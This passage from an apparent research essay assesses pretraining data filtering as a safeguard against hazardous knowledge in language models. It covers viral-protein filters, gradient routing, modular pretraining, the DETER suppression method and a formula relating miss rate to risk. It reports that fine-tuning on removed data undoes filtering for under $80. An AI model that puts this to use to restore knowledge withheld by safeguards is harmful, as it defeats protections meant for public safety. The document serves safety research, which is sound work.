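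In models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database) worsened the prediction of viral sequences almost two thirds as much as a broader filter that removed 4.8%. Predictions for virus families not on a filter's list were mostly unaffected, which suggests that a model learns about a family mainly from that family's own sequences.

Yet fine-tuning on the removed sequences, using $47 to $79 of rented computing, restored the largest model's ability to predict viral proteins. The study estimates that undoing the filtering of O'Brien and colleagues' language models would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Viral sequences are mostly public, but a good collection of weapons documents would be much harder to obtain.

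Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still performed better.

The study trained each model only once, and its tests measure prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. It still shows that a low miss rate is not enough to make a filter's effect durable, since this filter can have missed only very little and its effect was easy to undo.

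### Training methods that might tolerate misses

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues build on gradient routing, introduced in 2024, to confine hazardous knowledge to a reserved set of parameters that the developer later removes. The developer can also keep those parameters in a second version of the model for trusted users.

A missed document has no label, so training on it can update the whole network. The hope is that the reserved parameters will absorb much of what it teaches, because they already specialise in the subject.

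A later version adds modules to the network, one for each restricted subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that one training run with these modules can replace training many models on differently filtered data, and that the results stay close to those of filtering as models grow. The method also handled incomplete labels better than an alternative based on small add-on adapters, though the paper calls for further study of this benefit. Matching ordinary filtering is a limited achievement when labels are good. The method would be most valuable if it kept working as the share of labelled hazards fell, but someone would still need to label some of them.

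In their method, DETER, Glarou and Jaggi trained a model on the filtered corpus and, every 50 steps, added a step that made it worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The model also became worse at predicting medical text that those added steps had not used, so DETER could in principle counteract documents that the filter missed.

The advantage grew with model size. The method multiplied the medical fine-tuning needed after filtering by about 3 in the model with about 0.1 billion parameters, 4 in the one with about 0.2 billion, 14 in the one with about 0.5 billion, and 20 in the billion-parameter model described earlier. On medical questions, however, the two largest models were no better protected by the end of fine-tuning than models trained with token filtering. Performance in biology also fell somewhat more than it did under document filtering alone.

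These runs kept the filter fixed, so they don't show how the benefit changes with the number of misses. They also had a lot of text to suppress, about 5% of the corpus, whereas a weapons filter might flag a few hundred real hazards among millions of false alarms. Using a harmless chemistry paper for suppression damages the model's knowledge of chemistry, while deleting it only prevents the model from learning from that paper.

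### How low the miss rate has to be

The thinning formula can turn a goal into a miss rate. Suppose a developer wants the log odds to be at most d above what a perfect filter would achieve. Then

f ≤ τ(eᵈ − 1).

If the odds may be up to twice what they would be under perfect filtering, the miss rate f can be as high as τ. With τ at 0.015, that is 1.5%, or six of the 400 hazardous documents in the earlier example. Keeping the log odds within 0.1 of their value under perfect filtering would require a miss rate below 0.16%, which is less than one document. A developer could support the 1.5% figure by planting 200 representative documents and catching every one, but nobody has measured τ for weapons knowledge.

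A miss rate of 5–10% might be a reasonable target for a model that stays on the company's own servers, where monitoring can make up for some misses. In the chess example, that miss rate reduces a probability of 90% to about 37–50%.

For an open-weight model, a miss rate of 1–2% seems a more sensible aim. If the chess result carries over, reducing the rate from 3% to zero could make the missing knowledge about four times as expensive to restore. But no miss rate is low enough to stop someone who already has the relevant documents and can fine-tune a model. Four times a few dollars is still very little, and the protein filter cost under $80 to undo even though it had hardly any misses. Against that threat, controlling access to the documents or to the model matters more than the last few per cent of recall.

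These figures apply to each kind of hazard separately. If a filter misses six documents out of 400, and those six are the only ones on a particular method, f is 1 for that method despite the low average, and the filter has done nothing to stop the model from learning it.
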